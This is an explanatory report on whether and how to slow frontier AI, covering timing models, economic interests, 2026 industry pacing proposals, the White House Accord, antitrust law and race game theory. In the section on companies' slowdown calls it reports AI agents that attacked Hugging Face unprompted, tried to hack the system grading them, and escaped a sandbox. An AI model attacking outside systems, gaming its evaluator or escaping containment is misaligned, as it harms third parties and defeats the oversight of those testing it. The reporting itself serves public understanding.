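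About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that anyone who wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, must count these deaths. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a risky operation. The operation may become safer if the patient waits, but the disease may kill them first.

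Bostrom supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, giving people another 1,400 years on average. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy even if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, launching it would raise life expectancy only if the chance of it killing everyone were below 33%.

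Those limits apply to a choice between now and never. To find the best delay, Bostrom compares what each further year of waiting buys with what it costs. Say the risk of catastrophe is 20% and safety research reduces it by a tenth every year. Waiting a year cuts the risk by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them, or 2% of everyone, would have survived a launch. Cost and benefit are almost equal, so the best delay is only eight months. At a starting risk of 50%, a year's wait buys 5 points and costs about 1.25, and the best delay is 9.4 years. In general it is

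*t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],*

where *p* is the starting risk, *r* the rate at which it falls, and *m₀* and *m₁* the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero. Bostrom's results include:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None |
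| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Most of the delays are a few years or less, but launching at the best moment would still be risky. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best moment would come after 9.4 years, when the risk would still be about 19%.

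The timing of a pause also matters. Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they can examine the finished system. In one scenario, superintelligence is five years away, and risk falls by 5% a year until then and much faster for about 15 months afterwards. With a starting risk of 20%, the best plan would be to skip the five years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years before launch. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan fails if the first developer to build superintelligence will not pause, perhaps because a competitor is close behind.

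Bostrom assumed these rates of safety progress, and nobody has measured them. The number of people who would die during a delay is also uncertain. If doctors found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence, far fewer would die, and Bostrom accepts that waiting as long as 50 years might then make sense. Bostrom thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is decades away, but does not estimate how likely it is.

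### Learning about harm before relying on AI

Delay may also be worthwhile to avoid dangers much smaller than extinction. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) consider harms such as disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks. In their model, each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to be very harmful, and if it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. For example, they suggest that once schools depend on language models, they may be unable to remove them, even if the models damage learning.

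In one numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is still to come, which falls to about 8% after 20 years. The best policy is to let the safest sectors adopt first and to add others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points.

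If the technology raises growth by 1.8 percentage points, full adoption should take almost 60 years, longer than if it raised growth by less. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth means a worse disaster. Faster growth also makes the distant future so rich that a few years' delay removes only a small part of the total benefit. Private firms would adopt the technology faster than this, because they receive the extra output but bear only part of the harm.

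Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for slower adoption assumes that people will learn about the danger simply because time passes. If a harm shows up only when many people use the technology, a society that delays adoption will learn little about it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and suggest that trials in a few sectors might then be better. Their argument is about adoption, so it gives little support to a cap on training.

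### The danger of standing still

Slowing down is less attractive if the world is already dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, separate state risk, which comes from living with a certain level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from moving to the next one. State risk is high, for example, when many people can engineer viruses but vaccines take a year to make. If that stage lasts 20 years with a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk is 18%. If better technology ends it after ten years, the total is less than 10%. A permanent halt at that stage would eventually lead to catastrophe.

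Faster progress reduces extinction risk only if later stages of development are safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect them to be, because richer people have more to lose and can afford to spend more on protection. Their argument requires governments to act on what people want. Olson's work on collective action gives a reason to doubt that they will, since everyone shares the benefit of a lower extinction risk but a few firms may bear much of the cost.

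Their result also requires all technologies to speed up together, vaccines as well as engineered viruses. They give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of survival falls to zero. So the model offers little support for speeding up frontier AI alone while safety research continues at its old pace.

Most fears about superintelligence concern transition risk. If training each new generation of models carries a fixed danger, the total risk is the same whether companies train ten generations in five years or in twenty, and only cancelling some of them would reduce it. Slowing down helps if going faster makes each generation more dangerous. For example, if doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard, the ten generations take half as long but carry twice the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner include this possibility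 in the 2025 version of their paper and conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high, though growth beyond that rate does reduce safety.

### Old and young, rich and poor

People who agree on every fact about AI can still prefer different speeds, because they have different amounts to lose by waiting. Bostrom's formula shows this if the average of 40 remaining years is replaced with other figures. With risk falling by a tenth each year, the best delays are:

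| Years left without superintelligence | Best delay if risk starts at 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 4 months |
| 40 | 8 months | 9 years |
| 60 | 4 years | 13 years |

Fast progress may be an 80-year-old's only chance of a much longer life, while a 20-year-old can wait for the technology to become safer and still expect to be alive to use it. The formula understates this difference because it assumes the risk of death is constant throughout life, when 20-year-olds are very unlikely to die in the next decade. Seriously ill people of any age are in the same position as the old.

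This assumes that cures arrive soon after launch. If clinical trials and manufacturing took another 15 years, a person with ten years left would face the risk of catastrophe but probably die before benefiting. The very old might then want a longer delay than people of 50.

Income matters in Jones's model for a similar reason. If AI brings 10% annual growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, and risk aversion is 2, everyone would want to stop the AI once their consumption reached about $63,000 a year. A person who consumes $20,000 would want to run it for more than 11 years and accept an 11% risk of extinction. The average American would stop after 4.5 years, and someone already consuming $80,000 would never start. Bostrom also thinks the poor have less to lose and more to gain, and argues that a society that gives priority to its worst-off members should therefore move faster.

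But poor people gain from growth only if they receive some of it. If most of the growth went to owners of AI companies and chips, and the consumption of the person on $20,000 rose by 2% a year instead of 10%, that person would not want to run the AI at all. Nor do poor people benefit from medicine they cannot afford. How a country shares the gains from AI could therefore change how fast its citizens want AI to advance. An argument for speed on behalf of the poor is weak without a plan for getting the gains to them.

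People's opinions may not follow these interests. Bostrom notes that an old person may want AI to develop more slowly for a grandchild's sake, and a young person may want it to develop faster to help a parent. Häggström, aged 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he fears AI could kill everyone within seven years and that he finds Bostrom's position "abhorrent".

### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who are alive now, for whom a delay can be fatal. A delay can't kill future people, but they will never live if humanity becomes extinct, so someone who gives them equal weight has more reason to be patient. When the paper appeared on the forum LessWrong, a commenter complained that it stated its conclusions flatly, although they were very sensitive to its assumptions. A reply pointed out that the subtitle mentions "existing people".

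Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) calculates how long to delay superintelligence to give humanity the best chance of survival. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would add no more to that chance than a year of other dangers, such as nuclear war, would take away. Suppose those other dangers have a 0.1% chance of wiping out humanity each year and superintelligence would end them. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 38 years, and the remaining risk at launch is just under 1%. On the same assumptions about safety, the average living person would want to wait only 9.4 years and accept a 19% risk. Binder draws the worrying conclusion that AI developers who care mainly about their own survival should take bigger gambles than would be good for humanity.

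Jones estimates how much extinction risk would be acceptable in exchange for having AI now rather than never. With almost no discounting of the future, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI only makes people richer, but rises above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because every future generation would live longer. The 90% figure does not apply to a temporary delay. A 20-year delay would deny longer lives to some people living today, but nearly all future generations would still get them. For those generations, extinction is a much greater loss than the delay.

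Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same danger. Many people think extinction is much worse and would accept only a risk lower than any of Jones's figures. Future people have the largest stake in this question but no vote or lobby, so they depend on living people to make sacrifices for them.

### What if nobody uses the time?

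When safety research makes no progress, the best delay in Bostrom's table is zero, even at a risk of 80%, because people die while they wait and the launch remains just as dangerous. This is a strong objection to a pause with no plan for safety work, but a weaker one to proposals that specify who will do that work, such as the AI Futures Project's requirement that companies devote a quarter of their compute to it.

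Extra time can help institutions as well as technical research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while people and institutions would still work at their old speed. At ten times the historical speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in it, later wrote that the American government would have chosen a much riskier course if it had had only 24 hours to decide. A slower pace gives legislatures and courts more chances to notice and correct a mistake before the next change arrives.

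But governments that have not prepared for AI so far might not do so during a pause either. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not argue for slowing down, and much of what they recommend, such as starting early on laws for new kinds of technology, could begin today at the current pace. Bostrom adds that a pause could leave the world worse prepared. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could leap ahead once development resumed, and nobody would have had experience with the models in between.

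### Could a pause last for ever?

Bostrom describes two ways a short pause might become permanent. People tend to avoid immediate risks and accept distant ones, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. A government could sincerely plan to launch superintelligence in five years and make the same plan again five years later. Leaders might also always be fairly healthy and not very old, so each new group would have its own reasons to wait.

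The second mechanism depends on whether safety research is making progress. Suppose people value each year of life 3% less for every year it lies in the future, and the risk of catastrophe stays at 40%. By Bostrom's method, someone with 40 years left would launch at any risk below 44%, while someone with 60 years left would launch only below 34%. If people with 60 years left always made the decision, the pause would never end, although the average person would want it to. But if the risk fell by a tenth each year, even they would choose to launch after about 13 years. A pause is therefore much more likely to become permanent if it produces no safety progress.

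An endless pause can still be the right choice. If the risk stayed at 50%, the average person in this example would also refuse to launch. The objection is strongest when the danger has fallen but the ban remains, perhaps because the agency enforcing it has grown powerful or because the public has come to see the technology as unacceptable.

Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent a pause from becoming permanent unless one actor or an international body controlled the timing. The danger is therefore greatest with the pauses that are hardest to evade. A leading company that pauses alone will resume when a rival catches up, but under a worldwide ban with strict inspections there may be no rival. Katja Grace thinks people would not forget a technology they value, which is some reassurance, but people have not yet experienced the cures that a pause would postpone.

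Even a temporary pause could do harm if people didn't know when it would end. Gans (2024) cites research finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law. Investors and researchers, including some who would have worked on making AI safe, might similarly leave the field if they could not tell when work would resume. A fixed end date would reduce that uncertainty, but the pause might then end before AI was safe enough to launch.

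## Why have leading AI companies asked for a slower pace, and who objects?

In September 2026 the heads of four leading AI companies said they wanted frontier AI to advance more slowly. Support for the idea had been growing inside the companies since June, when Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, as Felstead notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They wanted the option of a slowdown but did not call for an immediate one. Amodei signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI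 and Meta AI.

Alarm grew that summer after a group of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during a test at OpenAI. Nobody had asked them to do this, and they also tried to hack the system grading them. Early in September the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

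### Amodei's proposal and the replies

A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei wanted a slower pace because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a large group of agents could go wrong. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and thought that an extra year or two of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, could greatly reduce the danger. Asking for a slower pace in 2023 made little sense to Amodei, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from their misbehaviour.

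The essay proposes three steps, which need not happen in strict order. First, every frontier company would give embedded evaluators lasting access, so that outsiders could check whether it kept its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify what the other does.

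Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, all publicly agreed with Amodei that day (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Amodei wanted the government to issue a "narrow waiver" from US antitrust (competition) law so that companies could discuss safety together. But Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

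David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March and still chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down without asking for anything in return. He objected to an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel", Constantin reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). He also opposed a government approval process that would replace product liability, the law that lets people sue over harm from a faulty product.

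President Trump rejected the calls for regulation on 14 September, asking why the companies wanted strong rules that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". A day later Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, gave almost the opposite account. Speaking personally, he said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted barriers to protect them from challengers, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). Either could be right, depending on the rule, because strict limits on the leaders' best products would cost them money, while expensive requirements for every newcomer would protect them.

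Four paying AI subscribers also objected. On 18 September they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for agreeing to slow down, which they said would make their subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that the subscribers did not object to companies asking Congress for regulation.

### The White House Accord

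On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the name Trump now prefers for AI. The company signers were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

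- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including whether it could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and that stop it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

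The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the Accord allows that governments might eventually turn its measures into law.

The Accord does not limit how fast companies may develop AI, and it sets no level of danger at which they must stop. It creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. It covers part of Amodei's first step, since companies promise to use an outside evaluator. But they need not give the evaluator the same access as an employee, and the evaluator reports to the company's own board. The Accord covers the common standards in the second step but not the limits on progress, and it leaves out the third step.

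A voluntary promise can still have some effect, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that falsely advertised its compliance might face a case. But opinions already differ on whether the Accord is enough. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks, who did not sign it, treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility for safety.

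### Four possible motives

If the executives sincerely fear AI, we would expect them to take costly precautions that work even when rivals do nothing, but not necessarily to stop releasing models. A company that stops alone gives up its lead and may make AI no safer, so executives who fear AI could release models on the same schedule as those who don't.

Some of what the companies have done is consistent with sincere concern. Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators before anyone required it to. Fortune reported that OpenAI said in late September it was pausing training for a second time, after its agents again escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Altman also delayed OpenAI's sale of shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions", though the delay may have cost less than it seems, because OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from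 private investors at the same time. But on the day of the Accord, OpenAI launched a range of more independent AI products, and the *New York Times* reported that its executives had dismissed safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

Anthropic went ahead with its own plan to sell shares. Karpf observes that Amodei's fear of AI was not strong enough to delay the sale. Amodei could answer that a safety-minded company needs money to stay at the frontier, where it can influence other AI companies. But new shareholders would count on growth, so they would have reason to resist a slower pace.

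Companies may also be asking for a slower pace because they fear lawsuits or a public backlash. If so, they would speak up after embarrassing incidents, prefer visible measures and seek legal protection. The timing fits, since the essay followed the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, but a sincere person would also become more worried after such an attack. Anthropic's prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is weak evidence of sincerity because companies list risks partly to protect themselves if investors sue.

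Amodei kept asking for binding rules after the Accord had given Anthropic an easy way to look responsible, and he set out proposals for legislation in November. This counts against publicity as Anthropic's main motive, since a company that mainly wanted good publicity would have had little reason to keep asking. Anthropic may also want protection from lawsuits, because a company that has passed an official safety test can point to it in court. The product liability that Sacks prefers would remove that advantage. Europe is already moving in his direction. Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026, European rules treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person need not prove the maker was careless. Liability does less to deter the worst disasters, since no company could pay for damage greater than everything it owns.

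A company might also want a slowdown to protect its lead. If so, the leader would probably ask for one, its rivals would probably resist, and the details would probably favour the leader. Anthropic was ahead when Amodei published the essay, and by Karpf's account all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. For example, other companies would have to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Amodei also writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

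But Anthropic's rivals did not resist. Altman, Musk and Hassabis would have little reason to support a plan that mainly kept Anthropic ahead of them. They might support one that kept all four companies ahead of everyone else, and that version of the charge fits the record better. Musk's interests are especially mixed, because SpaceX competes with Anthropic and also rents compute to it.

The remaining explanation is that the companies want relief from an expensive race. Each must train a better model because the others will, so all of them could save money by slowing down together. If so, the most financially stretched companies should be the keenest, and spending should fall once rivals agree. Anthropic fits, since its costs were growing faster than its revenue that quarter. Google fits less well, because Hassabis supported the idea too even though Google has a large advertising business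 to pay for its AI.

The companies' spending has shown no sign of easing so far. OpenAI was raising money, and Anthropic would owe much of what it has committed to spend on compute even if it trained fewer models. But Anthropic could use the spare compute to serve more customers. A shared limit on training might therefore raise profits without reducing total spending, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the companies were gaining from the limit or giving up profit for safety.

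### Who would lose from which slowdown?

Other parts of the industry earn money in different ways, so they have reasons to oppose different measures. The table below lists their interests, inferred from their main sources of income.

| Group | How it earns money | Likely to resist | Could probably accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller AI labs | Outside investment and some sales | Costly tests that apply to everyone | Limits on the largest companies only |
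| Developers of open models | Hosting, support, or another business that a free model promotes | Government approval before publishing weights | Voluntary tests |
| Venture investors | Selling stakes in start-ups that have grown | Rules that keep newcomers out | Limits on established companies |
| Chip companies | Selling processors and memory | A cap on total compute | Audits that leave orders unchanged |
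| Cloud companies | Renting out compute | A ban on data centres they plan to build | Limits on training that leave customers free to use AI |

Some staff at smaller labs have supported pacing, even though such labs are often said to need speed to catch up. John Schulman, chief scientist of the smaller lab Thinking Machines, signed the July statement and wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. A lab behind the frontier has less to fear from limits that apply only there. It may also worry, like anyone else, about what a more advanced competitor could release.

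Developers of open models are in a harder position. A company that sells access to a model on its own computers can withdraw it or add safeguards when something goes wrong, but nobody can recall a model's weights once the developer has published them and other people have copies. A safety test before release would therefore have to cover every later misuse, and a capable model may be unable to pass such a test. An earlier opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, objects to Amodei's request for federal power to block frontier models that fail independent tests. It compares this to makers of branded drugs writing approval rules so expensive that no generic drugs reach the market.

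A venture fund usually loses money on most of its start-ups and depends on a few that become very large. Rules that keep newcomers small would prevent those few successes. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied Yandle's theory to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, casting chief executives who ask for regulation as the bootleggers. His firm would profit from an open market, so he has an interest in the outcome too, though that does not make his warning about other people's motives wrong.

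Nvidia sells chips to most of the competing AI companies and gains when they all spend more. Signing the Accord put little of that revenue at risk, since none of the four layers reduces the number of chips its customers may buy. Huang said at the White House that trust and innovation "are not in conflict". A cap on training compute would reduce Nvidia's sales unless the companies bought as many chips as before and used them to serve customers.

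Cloud companies also benefit from high demand, but a ban on new data centres would make the buildings and equipment they already own scarcer. Google develops frontier models, rents out compute, and designs chips that a rival uses. A slowdown that hurt its research might help its rental business, so its support for pacing is harder to attribute to a single commercial motive than Nvidia's caution would be.

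### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Allyn's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that critics said a slowdown among the largest companies could strengthen them just as others were trying to catch up. Whether it would depends on who must slow down. Suppose a smaller lab is one year behind the leader and moving at the same speed. If a rule halves only the leader's speed, the smaller lab catches up in two years. If the rule halves everyone's speed, the smaller lab needs two years to get to where the leader is today, so the leader's advantage lasts twice as long.

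Compliance costs would also weigh more heavily on small labs. Testing and audits costing $50 million a year would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate, but half the revenue of a lab that earned $100 million. Legislators could avoid much of this disparity by applying the rules only to companies above a certain size or models above a certain level of capability. Amodei's three steps apply to frontier companies, which answers part of the criticism, but less so if the definition of "frontier" stays fixed, because ordinary models will eventually become as capable as today's best.

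Karpf's main objection concerns who would enforce the promises. Bank supervisors have power because the law requires their presence and allows heavy fines, whereas a company can dismiss evaluators it invited in. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators, since Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators on similar pay would depend on the same investors as the people they watch, and evaluators paid a fifth as much might hope for a job at the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to the one between Enron, an energy company that collapsed, and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had approved its books.

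In the essay, Amodei asks governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, which partly answers this objection. That would address companies' power to dismiss the evaluators but would not settle who pays them. A public body could address both problems by hiring evaluators with money from a levy on all frontier companies, but the evaluators would then depend on a government that might want AI to advance faster.

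Critics are more suspicious of the request for antitrust protection than of the safety tests. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse" and offers another way to organise safety talks. At a Senate hearing in September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which such powerful companies should get an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, and that Trump administration officials called the request "moat-digging".

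A broad exemption would go well beyond the narrow waiver for safety conversations in Amodei's essay. Two companies have little opportunity to raise prices when their engineers compare ways to detect a dangerous model, but much more when their executives agree on when to release their next models. Altman's statement that OpenAI could begin without an exemption suggests that the companies can already do some of this work, which makes a broad exemption harder to defend.

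### When agreeing to slow down breaks the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harm. But courts condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead warns that a court might treat a joint pause as a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and sell new models.

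The law applies to the agreement, so a company may slow down on its own for any reason. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which companies test their models for dangerous abilities. A company whose model fails the test stops work on it, other companies pause similar models, and everyone resumes once they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

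| Arrangement | Legal risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can trigger a pause | Uncertain, because one company's failed test would still hold back the others |
| The companies sign an agreement with one another to pause | High, because a court might condemn it automatically |

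To make a pause last, companies would need to notify one another, check that everyone had stopped, and penalise any that had not. Each of these steps would add to their legal risk, because it would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

Safety may not be a good enough defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more generous about AI, where a disaster could hurt people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn of years in court and damages of triple the customers' losses.

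The subscribers' lawsuit shows how little it takes to start such a case. Huamani reports that, by the plaintiffs' account, the coordination happened largely on 12 September, when the executives answered Amodei in public. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement by employees. They will have difficulty proving that the companies agreed to do something, since competitors may share an opinion, and even behave alike, without an agreement. Their case would be stronger if the companies later delayed their models at the same time, so acting on the September statements would increase the legal risk.

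Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. The Chamber is a business lobby and its panel was not a representative sample, although it says it chose contributors from across the political spectrum. One contributor said industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that if regulators accepted safety as an excuse for less competition, other industries would ask them to accept other social goals as excuses too. Several favoured business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it expects to challenge a particular plan.

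A review letter would reduce the risk from federal regulators, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to work together on safety than the dispute over a waiver suggests. For instance, a 1984 statute reduces possible damages from triple to single for joint research projects that companies disclose to the government. Research into safer training might qualify, but a promise not to do research would be much harder to fit under the statute.

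The president's signature also does not give antitrust immunity to the regular meetings the Accord calls for. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known of and approved their buying programmes. The Supreme Court held that this approval gave no immunity, because Congress had not authorised it. Companies could probably still meet to compare safety tests, but using the meetings to settle release dates would put them at legal risk.

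An act of Congress would remove most of the problem. If a law required developers to stop when a model crossed a certain level of danger, those that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with competitors. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

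## Could competing companies slow down without a law?

Antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to sign an agreement to slow down, but each may still slow down on its own. Whether a company gains from doing so depends on how its rivals respond. Economists study such choices with game theory, which models decisions whose results depend on what others do.

### How a shared disaster changes the game

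Suppose two companies must each decide whether to race to build superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. If one builds it safely, the winner gains 10 and the other company loses 10. If it goes wrong, both lose 90. When both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* analyses a game of this kind. With these numbers, a company's average scores are:

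| Chance of disaster | Company's choice | If its rival races | If its rival holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Race | −4.5 | 5 |
| 5% | Hold back | −14 | 0 |
| 20% | Race | −18 | −10 |
| 20% | Hold back | −26 | 0 |

At a 5% risk of disaster, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better to race whatever its rival does, so both race and score −4.5, although each would score 0 if both held back. At 20%, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which a company does better to race if its rival races and to hold back if its rival holds back. If winning is worth *W* and disaster is a loss of *D*, the game changes at a risk of *W/(W + D)*, which is 10% here. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10% or more, according to the essay.

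In a stag hunt, the obstacle to restraint is a lack of trust. At a 20% risk, a company does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to do the same. If the loss from falling behind were 30 instead of 10, that threshold would rise to about 62%. Fear of losing therefore makes restraint harder but doesn't rule it out. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar argument about states, describing the race between them as a trust dilemma.

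AI executives have described their own position similarly. When an interviewer asked Hassabis in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026).

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, companies may hold back if they meet repeatedly. Suppose the 5% scores apply every year, companies value next year's score at 90% of this year's, and each holds back until it catches the other racing. A company that cheats by racing gains 5 once but, if caught, loses 4.5 in every later year. Under a formula in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), restraint can last if companies have at least a 12% chance of catching a year's cheating. But restraint fails if one year's head start wins the race for good, because the other company can no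 longer punish the cheating.

Companies that look only at the next step may miss the benefit of restraint. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development earns more points than safe development in every round, but adds to a player's own risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 before accounting for that risk. Both therefore do better by playing safe if the final risk from unsafe play exceeds 13%.

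### Keeping pace with safety research

Real companies also choose how fast to go, and can change their minds. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can develop AI at any speed from 0, a pause, to 1, racing. The model has four parts:

- A firm's capability grows with its speed, and the more capable firm sets the frontier.
- A safety threshold marks how much capability the world can safely handle. It rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1.
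- The hazard is zero until the frontier passes the threshold. Beyond it there is a risk of disaster, which may increase with distance. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.
- A firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability rises, and shrinks at the smaller rate *β* as its rival's does.

If both firms race, each one's profit grows by *α − β* per period. If both stay exactly on the threshold, it grows by only *g(α − β)*, but they face no danger. Pacing together is at least as good as racing together when the hazard is no smaller than the growth they give up:

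*effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).*

The effective hazard is the constant hazard at which racing would be worth as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise over time. With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.1, or roughly a 10% chance of disaster per period.

This comparison alone doesn't show what the firms will do, because each controls only its own speed. Suppose the hazard is constant at 0.15 and firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.3 per period. If both firms start on the threshold, pacing together is worth five times a firm's current per-period profit, and racing together is worth four times. But a firm that raced while its rival kept pacing would get 6.7 times. A firm will hold back only if it expects its rival to notice and start racing too, which would cut the 6.7 to 4 if the response were immediate.

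A firm in a race also has little reason to slow down alone. If the leader drops to the safe speed while its rival keeps racing, the leader gives up *(1 − g)α*, or 0.2 per period, in growth from its own capability, and the rival's progress still reduces the leader's profit. Fudenberg and Koh therefore find three regions. An equilibrium here is a pair of plans in which neither firm could do better by changing only its own plan.

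| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below *(1 − g)(α − β)* | Below 0.1 | Racing only |
| From *(1 − g)(α − β)* to *(1 − g)α* | 0.1 to 0.2 | Racing or pacing |
| Above *(1 − g)α* | Above 0.2 | Pacing only |

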